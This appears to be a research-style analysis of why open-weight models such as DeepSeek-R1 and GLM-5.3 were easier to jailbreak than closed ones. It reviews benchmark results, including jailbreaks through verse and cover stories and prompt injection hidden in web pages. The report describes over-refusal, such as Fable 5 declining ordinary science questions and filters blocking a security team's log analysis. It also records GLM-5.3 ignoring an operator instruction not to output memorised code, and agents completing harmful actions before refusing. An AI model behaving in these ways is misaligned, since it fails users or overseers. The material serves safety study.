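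Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 could separate the two effects. Anthropic says that the two, which it announced together, share the same underlying model, and it described new safeguards for Fable 5. Running the same jailbreaks on both would show how much those safeguards add, provided that Mythos 5 runs without them. Anthropic's assessment of the two covered misaligned behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and it assumed that Fable 5 would behave much like Mythos 5 because of the shared model. That assumption is reasonable for behaviour that comes from the weights, but it leaves out the effect of the filters.

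## The view that open developers chose to refuse less

Jailbreak testers count an answer as a failure if the request is on their list of things a model should refuse. The developer's list may be shorter. If DeepSeek never meant R1 to refuse requests for song lyrics, R1 broke no safeguard by supplying them. On this view, part of the gap in jailbreak rates between open and closed models is a difference in refusal policy, and some users see the more permissive policy as an advantage.

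If a developer deliberately allows a request, rather than failing to block it, the model should answer when asked plainly, without a jailbreak, and in whatever language the user writes. The developer's own published rules should not forbid the answer either.

### Song lyrics on HarmBench

DeepSeek gave an explanation of this kind for R1's poor score on HarmBench, blaming copyright requests that R1 did not refuse, such as one for the lyrics of Louis Armstrong's "What a Wonderful World".

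Only 100 of HarmBench's requests concern copyright, which limits how much they can explain. DeepSeek's published scores fit a test of 300 requests. R1 failed 195 of them when the grader also read its reasoning, and 126 when the grader read only its answers. OpenAI's o1 failed 48. R1's extra failures were therefore:

195 − 48 = 147 with the reasoning included

126 − 48 = 78 on the answers alone

Even if R1 failed every copyright request and o1 failed none, copyright would account for only 100 of the 147, so at least 47 must have been about something else.

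R1 also failed 30% of the HarmBench requests in the test by Marjanović and colleagues, which left copyright out. Copyright therefore probably does not explain the whole difference, though the answers alone would allow it. If DeepSeek's test contained all 100 copyright requests and R1 failed the other 200 at the same 30% rate, then 66 of its 126 failures were on copyright requests and 60 were on the others. The share of the gap this explains depends on o1's 48 failures. Copyright accounts for 18 of R1's 78 extra failures if all of o1's were on copyright requests, and for 66 if none were. DeepSeek's explanation could thus cover anything from about a quarter of the gap to most of it, and only a breakdown by category would show how much.

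DeepSeek also probably had not decided to allow such answers. None of the 11 standards in its filter mentions copyright by name, although one requires answers to comply with local laws. But the list of harms behind its in-house safety test includes intellectual property infringement. With the filter on, R1's failures on HarmBench fell from 195 to 32, so if R1 had failed all 100 copyright requests, the filter must have blocked at least 68 of them. If DeepSeek had been content for R1 to recite lyrics, it would have had little reason to block them on its own service. More likely, it disapproved of these answers but gave low priority to preventing them in training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had no filter, scored 83.0 on HarmBench, almost level with o1.

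Copyright explains even less of the other 2025 results. The FlagEval group left copyright out of its plain requests, and R1-0528 still answered 30% of them. Cisco's 50 requests probably included about a dozen on copyright, but R1 also complied with all the others.

### Rejecting a request and answering it safely

Developers also disagree about how a model should respond to a risky question. It can decline in a sentence, or it can discuss the subject, warn about the danger and leave out the harmful part. DeepSeek preferred the second approach, and it counted the two kinds of response separately in its in-house test, as "rejected" and "safe".

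OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were at opposite extremes. The table gives their results and R1's on the 1,120 questions without jailbreaks. R1 ran without its filter.

| Kind of question | o1 unsafe | o1 rejected | Claude unsafe | Claude rejected | R1 unsafe | R1 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 7.2% | 37.8% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 19.7% | 3.8% |
| Illegal activities | 12.3% | 54.8% | 14.1% | 4.5% | 28.9% | 8.6% |
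| Harm to people | 5.0% | 73.5% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% | 6.0% |
| Ethical issues | 8.8% | 34.4% | 7.5% | 0.6% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| All questions | 9.0% | 50.4% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 25.2% | 5.6% |

o1 rejected half of the questions and Claude hardly any, yet their unsafe rates differed by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Claude gave a safe answer to 85.7% of the questions and o1 to 40.6%. Anyone who judged the two models by how often they refused would have thought Claude far more dangerous, and a grader that looks for stock refusal phrases would have made the same mistake.

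R1 refused about as few questions as Claude did, but its answers were unsafe more than twice as often. A tendency to answer rather than refuse cannot explain R1's result, because Claude apparently had the same tendency and gave fewer unsafe answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to nearly a third of questions about harm to people, such as violence or invasions of privacy.

Claude's approach may make it more vulnerable to jailbreaks, since DeepSeek's jailbreak templates raised Claude's unsafe rate much more than o1's. A model already discussing a dangerous subject may be easier to push into the harmful part. But filters on OpenAI's servers could also have caused the difference.

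### Rules in Chinese and in English

Ying and colleagues built their test from a Chinese government standard, so it does not depend on American companies' policies. Averaged over V3 and R1, unsafe answers were 21.7 percentage points more common in English than in Chinese, but the gap was 39.8 points for R1 and only 3.6 for V3.

| Category in the Chinese standard | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
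|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infringement of people's rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |

The first category covers subjects such as subverting the state, separatism, promoting terrorism and false information. Both DeepSeek models did best in this category when tested in Chinese. Ying and colleagues also tested five other Chinese models, and four of them did best, or tied for best, in the same category. Chinese developers seem to have trained hardest on what their regulator cares about most. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, notes that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier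 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

This gives the policy explanation some support. A benchmark based on American usage policies will make a model look worse if its developer was working to a different list. But the policy explanation cannot account for R1's results in English, where R1 broke the Chinese rules as well. A rule against inciting ethnic hatred applies in any language, and V3, from the same company, followed the Chinese rules almost as well in English as in Chinese. The more likely cause is that R1 learned its refusals mainly in Chinese and they did not carry over to English. HarmBench's requests are in English, so Cisco and others probably tested R1 in the language where it was weakest.

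The weakness in English may be less general than the table suggests. In DeepSeek's own test in 50 languages, R1 without its filter scored at least 60% of the possible points in every language.

### Offensive tasks without a jailbreak

In 2026, several teams found that open-weight models would do work that a cautious developer might train a model to refuse, without a jailbreak. The Next Web described tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology, meaning biology with both legitimate and harmful applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it.

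By the usual definition, GLM-5.2 had no coverage of these tasks. That could reflect a decision by Z.ai to permit them or a lack of training to refuse them. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model, so there is no stated policy to compare with the result. Opus 4.7's result has a drawback too, because professional security testers use the same techniques and would have found the model useless for this work.

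Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows why reports that a model "did not refuse" need to be compared carefully. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

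The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average in the same simulation, so they were not refusing either. The testers had turned off the filters around the American models to measure what they could do. Like CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, the test therefore provides little evidence about which developer trained its model to refuse more.

Irregular, an AI security company, found no refusals when it tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In these scenarios, an attacker has to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failed attempts. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 attempted all 13 and completed three at least once. Irregular used the officially released weights, so nobody had removed refusals beforehand.

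Closed models had also done this kind of work for Irregular. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, so it refused at most one, though the tests were not identical. The absence of refusals in a simulated network, where the tester is plainly running an exercise, may reflect the task more than the developer.

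GLM-5.3's behavior when the harm was obvious is more informative. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic tests in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. According to *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, the model refused openly harmful requests when Anthropic made them directly. The 64% figure is how often it complied when the request came with a misleading cover story.

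Z.ai had therefore trained GLM-5.3 to refuse at least some attacks, and it delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing. Its policy seems to have been to help with security work but not with openly malicious requests, and the model told them apart by relying on what the user told it. Anthropic, which made the Claude models that withstood the same attacks, competes with Z.ai. Those models also had all their safeguards in place, so the comparison does not separate the effect of refusal training from that of other safeguards.

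### Whether refusing less is a fault

The best-known argument for models that refuse less comes from a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

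The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. It called the problem an asymmetry because the attacker was not bound by any usage policy, while the filters blocked the people responding to the attack.

The incident is evidence that the filters were too crude, because they blocked the log for the words in it. Reading a log of an attack after the event is not an offensive task, and most refusal policies would presumably allow it. The incident does not show that a model should help anyone write an exploit. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to keep the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on its own systems, which is an advantage of self-hosting whatever the model refuses. The company said that its experience was "not an argument against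 safety measures on hosted models".

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, claims more broadly that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. In his example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Neither cites a measurement of how much attackers and defenders have gained from open models. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models because its business is based on them.

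Those who want stricter refusals also argue that harm does not depend on intent. An exploit does the same damage whether the person who asked for it was a criminal or a tester whose computer was later hacked. A model cannot check what users say about themselves, so a policy of helping people with good intentions in practice helps anyone who claims to have them. The cover stories that worked on GLM-5.3 are an example. Hugging Face's complaint involves the same problem, since the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker.

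A simple calculation separates what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a fraction q of the people who make a certain request are malicious, that each legitimate user gains a benefit b from the answer, and that each malicious user does damage h with it. Answering everyone does more good than harm if

(1 − q) × b > q × h

If one person in a thousand is malicious, answering is worthwhile unless the damage h from a malicious user is more than 999 times the benefit to a legitimate one. A request to explain a common software flaw would probably pass this test, and a request for a nerve agent would not. Refusals do harm when they also stop legitimate users. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, declined more than a third of a set of ordinary graduate-level science questions. The calculation also takes into account damage that a malicious user could have done without the model, so h should be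 small where the same help is easy to get elsewhere.

Openness changes the result because it holds q constant. A company that runs its model as a service can check who its users are and so reduce the share of malicious users who get an answer. OpenAI, for example, limits cybersecurity help for accounts it considers higher risk. A developer that releases weights has to choose one policy for everyone. The stakes also rise with capability. AISI, the British institute that tested Kimi K3, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts GLM-5.2's running cost at roughly half that of leading closed models. Its capability and lower cost make it more useful to both defenders and attackers.

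An organisation running an open model can set its own rules, for example by instructing the model not to do certain things, but Irregular's tests suggest that the model may not follow them. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code reproduced from memory, and the model repeatedly output such code anyway to reach the correct answer. An instruction about memorised code is not a safety rule, but an operator who relies on written instructions alone also depends on the model following them.

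There is also no agreed list of cybersecurity tasks that a model should refuse. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, point out that existing benchmarks mostly measure how well agents carry out offensive tasks and neglect when agents should decline them. They propose criteria for tasks that warrant refusal and a way to test agents against them. Until developers accept criteria like these, a report that a model "refused none" of a set of security tasks does not establish that anything went wrong.

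### The 2025 results that policy does not explain

That uncertainty does not apply to most of the requests in the 2025 tests. DeepSeek's filter standards forbid help with cybercrime, weapons and drugs, yet R1-0528 answered many of the FlagEval group's plain requests on these subjects. DeepSeek wrote the standards for its own service, but it advised companies that deploy R1 to install a similar filter, which suggests that it saw these answers as a problem wherever the model was running.

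DeepSeek's in-house test is the best evidence against the policy explanation, because the company wrote both the questions and the grading rules, so the answers graded unsafe are ones that DeepSeek itself considered unsafe. R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time when asked plainly and 85.9% of the time under attack. Even if DeepSeek deliberately permitted all the unsafe answers to plain questions, about 71% of the failures under attack came from questions that R1 had handled acceptably without an attack. If DeepSeek had chosen to allow those answers too, R1 would not have needed to be tricked into giving them.

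The self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found in other open models is also evidence that their developers did not deliberately allow harmful answers. If the developers had trained these models to treat harmful requests as acceptable, the models would not have needed made-up justifications to comply.

In CAISI's 2025 test, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, which were unlike the ambiguous security work that a permissive policy might reasonably allow. Some of that compliance may reflect gaps in refusal training rather than refusals that failed, but DeepSeek's own rules for its service prohibited help with crime. For policy to explain the result, the company would have had to intend its model to give help that it blocked on its own website.

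## Openness or the developer

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how it responds to prompts. If open-weight models are easier to jailbreak by prompting, the direct cause must be something that usually accompanies release. One possibility is that open models lack filters. Developers may also tend to release smaller models, which run on ordinary hardware, or the companies that release weights may happen to be those that train refusals less well.

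Openness helps attackers directly by letting them study the weights to search for prompts that work. That cannot explain these results, because the attackers only sent prompts and read the answers.

The best comparison is between open and closed models from the same developer. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model in 120-billion and 20-billion-parameter versions, within days of its closed model GPT-5. Under attack, gpt-oss should resemble DeepSeek's models if something about open release weakens refusals, or GPT-5 if the developer matters more.

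### gpt-oss on single requests

NIST gave no separate jailbreak figure for gpt-oss in 2025, only the 8% average for the American models. If that is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% (4 × 8%) of the malicious requests, far below R1-0528's 94%. The FlagEval group's fixed jailbreak prompts also failed all 96 times against gpt-oss-120b.

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested an attack that rewrites a harmful request as verse, changing its style but keeping its meaning. They tried it on 25 models from nine developers, with one attempt per prompt and each provider's default safety settings.

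The researchers used two sets of prompts. The first was 20 poems they wrote themselves, 14 of them about weapons of mass destruction or hacking. The second was 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, with 100 in each of 12 categories of harm. They sent these requests in prose, then had R1 turn them into verse and sent them again. Three open-weight models graded the answers by majority vote, and the researchers checked the grades against human ratings of 600 answers.

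| Model | Weights | 1,200 requests in prose | Same requests in verse | 20 hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 0.8% | 8.9% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 3.9% | 23.3% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | closed | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 13.3% | 67.6% | 85% |

On the 1,200 requests in verse, gpt-oss-120b was within 3 points of GPT-5 and 59 points better than R1. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly as R1. These results fit the view that the developer matters far more than whether it releases the weights.

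The results for the 20 hand-written poems were less clear-cut. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave harmful answers to 10 and its closed model, GPT-5, to two, which put gpt-oss-120b about halfway between GPT-5 and R1. With 20 poems, the 95% interval for gpt-oss-120b is about 30–70%, but the eight-poem gap between it and GPT-5 is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Filters could explain part of the difference. Most of the hand-written poems were about weapons or hacking, the subjects providers are most likely to screen with classifiers, and gpt-oss had no classifiers unless its host added them. Only one of the 12 categories in the larger set is about such weapons. The hand-written poems may also have been better attacks, which GPT-5's training resisted and gpt-oss's training did not. Testing GPT-5 on these poems with its filters off would settle the question, but nobody has published such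 results.

Two of the three judges were gpt-oss-120b and R1, so they helped grade their own answers. A judge that graded itself leniently would still need a second vote, so self-grading could matter for the 3-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 but hardly for the 59-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and R1.

### gpt-oss as an agent

Tests of agents seem at first to give a different result for gpt-oss. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and gave agents tasks in them. In 1,878 of the tasks, the user tried to make the agent do something harmful. A program then checked whether the harm had happened in the simulated service, for example whether an unauthorised payment had gone through.

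The researchers had an automated attacker refine each attack for up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, then used the finished attacks on every other agent. They also ran 2,806 ordinary tasks without attacks to measure how capable each agent was. The agents ran in several frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the steps of a task.

| Framework | Model | Weights | Harmful goals achieved | Ordinary tasks completed |
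|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b | open | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | closed | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | closed | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | closed | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | closed | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 47.9% | 87.0% |
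| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 26.9% | 80.8% |

By the raw figures, gpt-oss-120b was safer than OpenAI's two closed models in the same framework. This held even in file management, its worst domain among those where a comparison with GPT-5.4 is useful. There gpt-oss-120b achieved 70.0% of the harmful goals, compared with 84.0% for GPT-5.4.

The last column shows why that ranking is misleading. gpt-oss-120b completed barely a third of the ordinary tasks, so it probably failed at many harmful ones because it lacked the skill. It was also the only model in the table that achieved a larger share of the harmful goals than of the ordinary ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, but a model held back mainly by its refusals should achieve a smaller share of the harmful goals. Chen and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss-120b complied with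 most attacks but often failed to carry them out.

An agent test can rank two models differently from a test of single requests. A grader reading a chatbot's answer can count it as harmful even if it would not work in practice, but Chen and colleagues counted only completed harm. Their method lowers the measured risk of weak models and raises that of strong ones.

Agents in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. A grader who saw only the final message would mark such an agent as safe, even if a payment had already gone through. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because these frameworks call several tools in one batch, which leaves the model little chance to consider each result.

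The harm in an agent task can also be harder to recognise. Almost all the agents refused malicious goals stated in plain words. The refined attacks worked best for harms such as leaking data, which take several steps that each look like normal work, and worst for plainly forbidden content. A developer could train a model to refuse a request for a weapon without teaching it to notice that three routine file operations together amount to theft.

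The framework also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 achieved 58.8% of the harmful goals in OpenAI's framework but 38.6% in OpenClaw, though it did almost equally well on ordinary tasks in both. The attacks were tuned on the stand-in agent, GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, so they may also have worked better against OpenAI's models there than attacks tuned on another agent would have.

A fair comparison therefore needs models of similar ability in the same framework. Among the agents running in OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro achieved 59.6% of the harmful goals, compared with 38.6% for GPT-5.2 and 28.9% for GPT-5.5, and all three completed about 80–86% of ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues inferred from this that agents built on open-weight models are easier to misuse. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only open-weight model in that comparison, so the gap could come from openness or from other differences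 between DeepSeek and OpenAI.

### Developers compared in the poetry study

Bisconti and colleagues tested enough models to separate the effect of openness from that of the developer. They concluded that vulnerability depended more on the developer and that closed models had no systematic advantage. Their figures only partly support the second conclusion. The 13 closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, gave harmful answers to an average of 49% of the hand-written poems, compared with 76% for the 12 open models. On the 1,200 requests in verse, the averages were 33% and 54%.

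Most of that difference comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table separates their closed models, and gpt-oss, from everyone else's.

| Group | Models | Requests in prose | Requests in verse | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, OpenAI and Anthropic | 6 | 1.7% | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| Open, OpenAI (gpt-oss) | 2 | 2.4% | 16.1% | 57.5% |
| Closed, other developers | 7 | 10.9% | 57.1% | 75.7% |
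| Open, other developers | 10 | 11.1% | 61.7% | 80.0% |

Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, closed models did hardly better than open ones on any of the three tests. The seven closed models are from Google, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral, and the ten open ones are from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and Moonshot AI. Excluding the two strongest developers was bound to make the closed models look worse, but it could still have left them clearly ahead of the open ones.

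Among companies that release both kinds of model, the open models were not always easier to jailbreak. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max gave harmful answers to 55% of the requests in verse, compared with 69% for its much smaller open Qwen3-32B, but on the hand-written poems the closed model did worse, with 90% compared with 70%. Mistral's closed reasoning model, Magistral Medium, did worse on both sets than the company's two open models. OpenAI's open models did worse than its closed models on both sets, by about 12 percentage points on the requests in verse.

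These gaps within companies are much smaller than the gaps between them. The average jailbreak rate for requests in verse ranged from 5% for Anthropic and 9% for OpenAI to 66% for Google and 72% for DeepSeek. A model's provider was a far better predictor of its rate than whether its weights were public.

These figures include the effect of any filters on the closed models' servers. If Google, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral had run effective filters, their closed models should have done much better than other companies' open ones. They did not, so either these companies had no such filters by default or the filters failed to stop prompts written in verse.

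### Prompt injection with reasoning on and off

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) compared open and closed models on a different kind of attack. The researchers were mainly from Lakera, an AI security company, with others from Britain's AI Security Institute. Their benchmark freezes an agent at the moment of attack. In one of its ten scenarios, a travel assistant has just read a web page containing hidden instructions, and the benchmark checks whether the assistant's next output includes the attacker's link.

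To get strong attacks, they turned the scenarios into a game, in which players produced 194,331 unique attacks. From the successful ones they chose 210, and ran each five times against every version of its scenario. They gave every answer a score from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfilled the attacker's aim, and a model's vulnerability score is the average over all scenarios, attacks and repeats. Each scenario has three versions with different defences, so a model's score rests on

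10 scenarios × 3 versions × 21 attacks × 5 repeats = 3,150 answers

Lower scores are better. The table shows some of the models with their reasoning switched on.

| Model | Weights | Vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | closed | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 0.34 |
| o4-mini | closed | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 0.44 |
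| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | open | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | open | 0.59 |

gpt-oss-120b is closer here to R1-0528 than to GPT-5, the reverse of its result on the requests in verse. It is also only slightly behind o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from a few months earlier. That small gap may even understate the difference, because the players had practised on o4-mini and not on gpt-oss. On the other hand, the researchers found that dropping the attacks written against a model from that model's own score left the ranking unchanged.

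This benchmark is the best evidence against treating gpt-oss as GPT-5 with its weights published. But nine of its ten scenarios involve attacks such as planting links, extracting confidential instructions or sending unauthorised emails. The only one that tests content safety involves getting a mental-health chatbot to swear. A developer could train a model to refuse dangerous requests well without making it good at distinguishing its user's instructions from an intruder's, and OpenAI may have done so.

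The best models in the full ranking of 34 were closed, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at the top. Bazinska and colleagues warned that closed systems usually come with extra guardrails, whereas they tested the open models directly. They called this a comparison of "system-level security for closed weights versus model-level security for open weights". Even so, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 Thinking did better than OpenAI's later GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

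They also ran 13 models with reasoning switched on and off, and most were less vulnerable with it on. The exceptions were two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano. The overall result seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that a distilled DeepSeek model became much safer when it skipped its chain of thought.

The two results can both be right. Every model that Bazinska and colleagues tested with reasoning on and off was closed, so they did not test whether reasoning helps an open-weight model. The attacks also differed. Longer reasoning may help a model recognize that a web page has no authority to give it orders, but it can also lead a model to justify complying with a harmful request from its own user, as Yong and Bach saw. Switching reasoning off also does not undo the training that taught a model to reason, so the comparison by Bazinska and colleagues cannot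 show whether that training weakened the model's refusals.

### Harmful instructions to a robot

The largest gap between open and closed models appeared in a simulated hospital. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a virtual robot in a patient's room and sent each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medicine. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

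The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open ones. The closed models did not achieve their lower rate by refusing everything. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each instruction as a harmless one and found no link across the models between low violation rates and wrongful refusals. Some of the safest models did often refuse harmless instructions, including Claude Opus 4.6, which refused about a third of them.

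The test used plain instructions with no jailbreak, so it measures the coverage of the models' refusals, not their robustness. The researchers also switched reasoning off wherever they could. Even so, a 49-point gap is a serious challenge to the view that openness hardly matters.

Size and age explain part of the gap between open and closed models. The open models ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the larger and newer ones broke the principles less often. The open group also contained a disproportionate number of older models. Seventeen of the 46 were versions of Meta's Llama, including several medical models that other groups had made from 2024 releases. All 17 had violation rates above 60%.

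Nakao and Takemoto estimated the two effects with a regression on 45 of the open models. For a model of average size and age, the expected violation rate was 69.2%. It fell by 10.5 points for each standard deviation of extra size (on a logarithmic scale) and by 13.0 points for each standard deviation of later release. A model two standard deviations above average on both would therefore have an expected rate of

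69.2 − (2 × 10.5) − (2 × 13.0) = 22.2%

That is about the median for closed models. But size and age would explain the whole gap only if the typical closed model were that much larger and newer than the average open one. Developers of closed models don't publish their sizes, so the difference in size can't be checked. The difference in age is doubtful, because the closed group goes back to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024, and closed models had lower jailbreak rates than open ones released at about the same time. Size and age probably account for much of the gap but not all of it.

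After these adjustments, the developer made no measurable difference among the open models. This seems to contradict the poetry study, but the regression covered only four model families, and the researchers called the result suggestive. The test did not include gpt-oss, which would have been the most useful open model to add.

The only large comparison within one company is between Google's closed Gemini models, which had an average violation rate of 28.0%, and its open Gemma models, which averaged 64.4%. The Gemma models are small (the smallest one tested has 1 billion parameters), so size could again explain the difference. If so, openness still matters indirectly, because a developer that wants people to run a model on their own computers has to make it small.

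Filters are a less likely explanation here than in the other tests, because a classifier built to detect weapons or malware would not be expected to block an instruction to ignore an alarm. The closed models' own training probably explains most of the difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have evidently trained their closed models to resist such instructions more successfully than most developers have trained open ones. These results call for some caution because GPT models wrote the instructions and judged the responses. This might have favoured OpenAI's models, although Claude and Gemini did better than OpenAI's on average.

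The effect of model size varied. Bazinska and colleagues found that larger models were no more secure than smaller ones without reasoning and only modestly more secure with it. In the poetry study, GPT-5-nano resisted better than GPT-5, possibly because it could not understand the requests in the poems, while gpt-oss-20b did worse than gpt-oss-120b. Small models may be worse at refusing plain instructions but harder to fool with clever ones.

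### Mixture-of-experts architecture

Wu, Li and Ni (2025), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, attributed DeepSeek's results to the structure of its models. If they are right, neither openness nor the developer's effort was the cause. DeepSeek uses a mixture-of-experts architecture, which replaces some of the network's layers with a pool of smaller subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a gating mechanism picks the few experts that seem most relevant and leaves the rest idle, which saves a lot of computation. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

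If safety training mostly adjusts the experts that handle ordinary harmful requests, an unusually worded request could go to experts that the training barely changed. After testing seven kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench's requests, Wu and colleagues argued that this happened in DeepSeek's models. The models were more vulnerable than GPT-4 to hand-written jailbreaks but resisted some automated attacks well. The researchers attributed that resistance to the mixture-of-experts architecture too, and credited GPT-4 Turbo's steadier refusals to a dense design and training on human feedback.

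It is plausible that architecture affects how easily a model is jailbroken, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models also differ in data, training and filters. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so the claim that it is dense is an assumption.

Closer comparisons count against the idea that a mixture-of-experts architecture makes models easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share this architecture and a base model, yet R1 was much easier to jailbreak in the company's own test. Dense models also answered many harmful requests, including R1's distilled versions and, in Cisco's test, Llama 3.1 405B.

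gpt-oss is a mixture-of-experts model too. In the poetry study, nine of the 12 open models have that architecture, and their rates on the requests in verse ran from 9% for gpt-oss-120b to 77% for DeepSeek-V3.1, with an average of 49%. The three dense ones, Qwen3-32B and Mistral's two, all had rates between 65% and 70%. Three dense models are too few to show that a dense design is worse, but a mixture-of-experts design clearly doesn't prevent a developer from training a model to resist. Routing could still explain why particular prompts get through. Testing that would mean recording which experts are active when a model refuses a request and when it complies with the same request reworded, then changing the routing to see whether the answer changes.

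## Whether the gap had narrowed by 2026

In CAISI's September 2025 test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8%. No published test repeats that comparison on 2026 models. Newer tests used different requests, attacks and graders, so they can show the direction of the change but not its size.

By late 2026, leading Chinese open-weight models, unlike R1, refused nearly all openly harmful requests when asked plainly. Under jailbreak attacks, however, models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still gave harmful answers almost every time, while the best-defended closed models had become much harder to jailbreak. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 held up better than other Chinese models against public jailbreaks. Closed models from Google and xAI, which had done badly in several tests in 2025, were still easy to jailbreak.

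### Plain harmful requests

In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro harmful requests without any jailbreak, as a baseline for their attacks. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the model refused them all. A year earlier, R1-0528 had answered 40% of the FlagEval group's plain requests about weapons and drugs and 75% of those about cybercrime. The 2026 requests may have been more blatant than FlagEval's, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 75% to zero.

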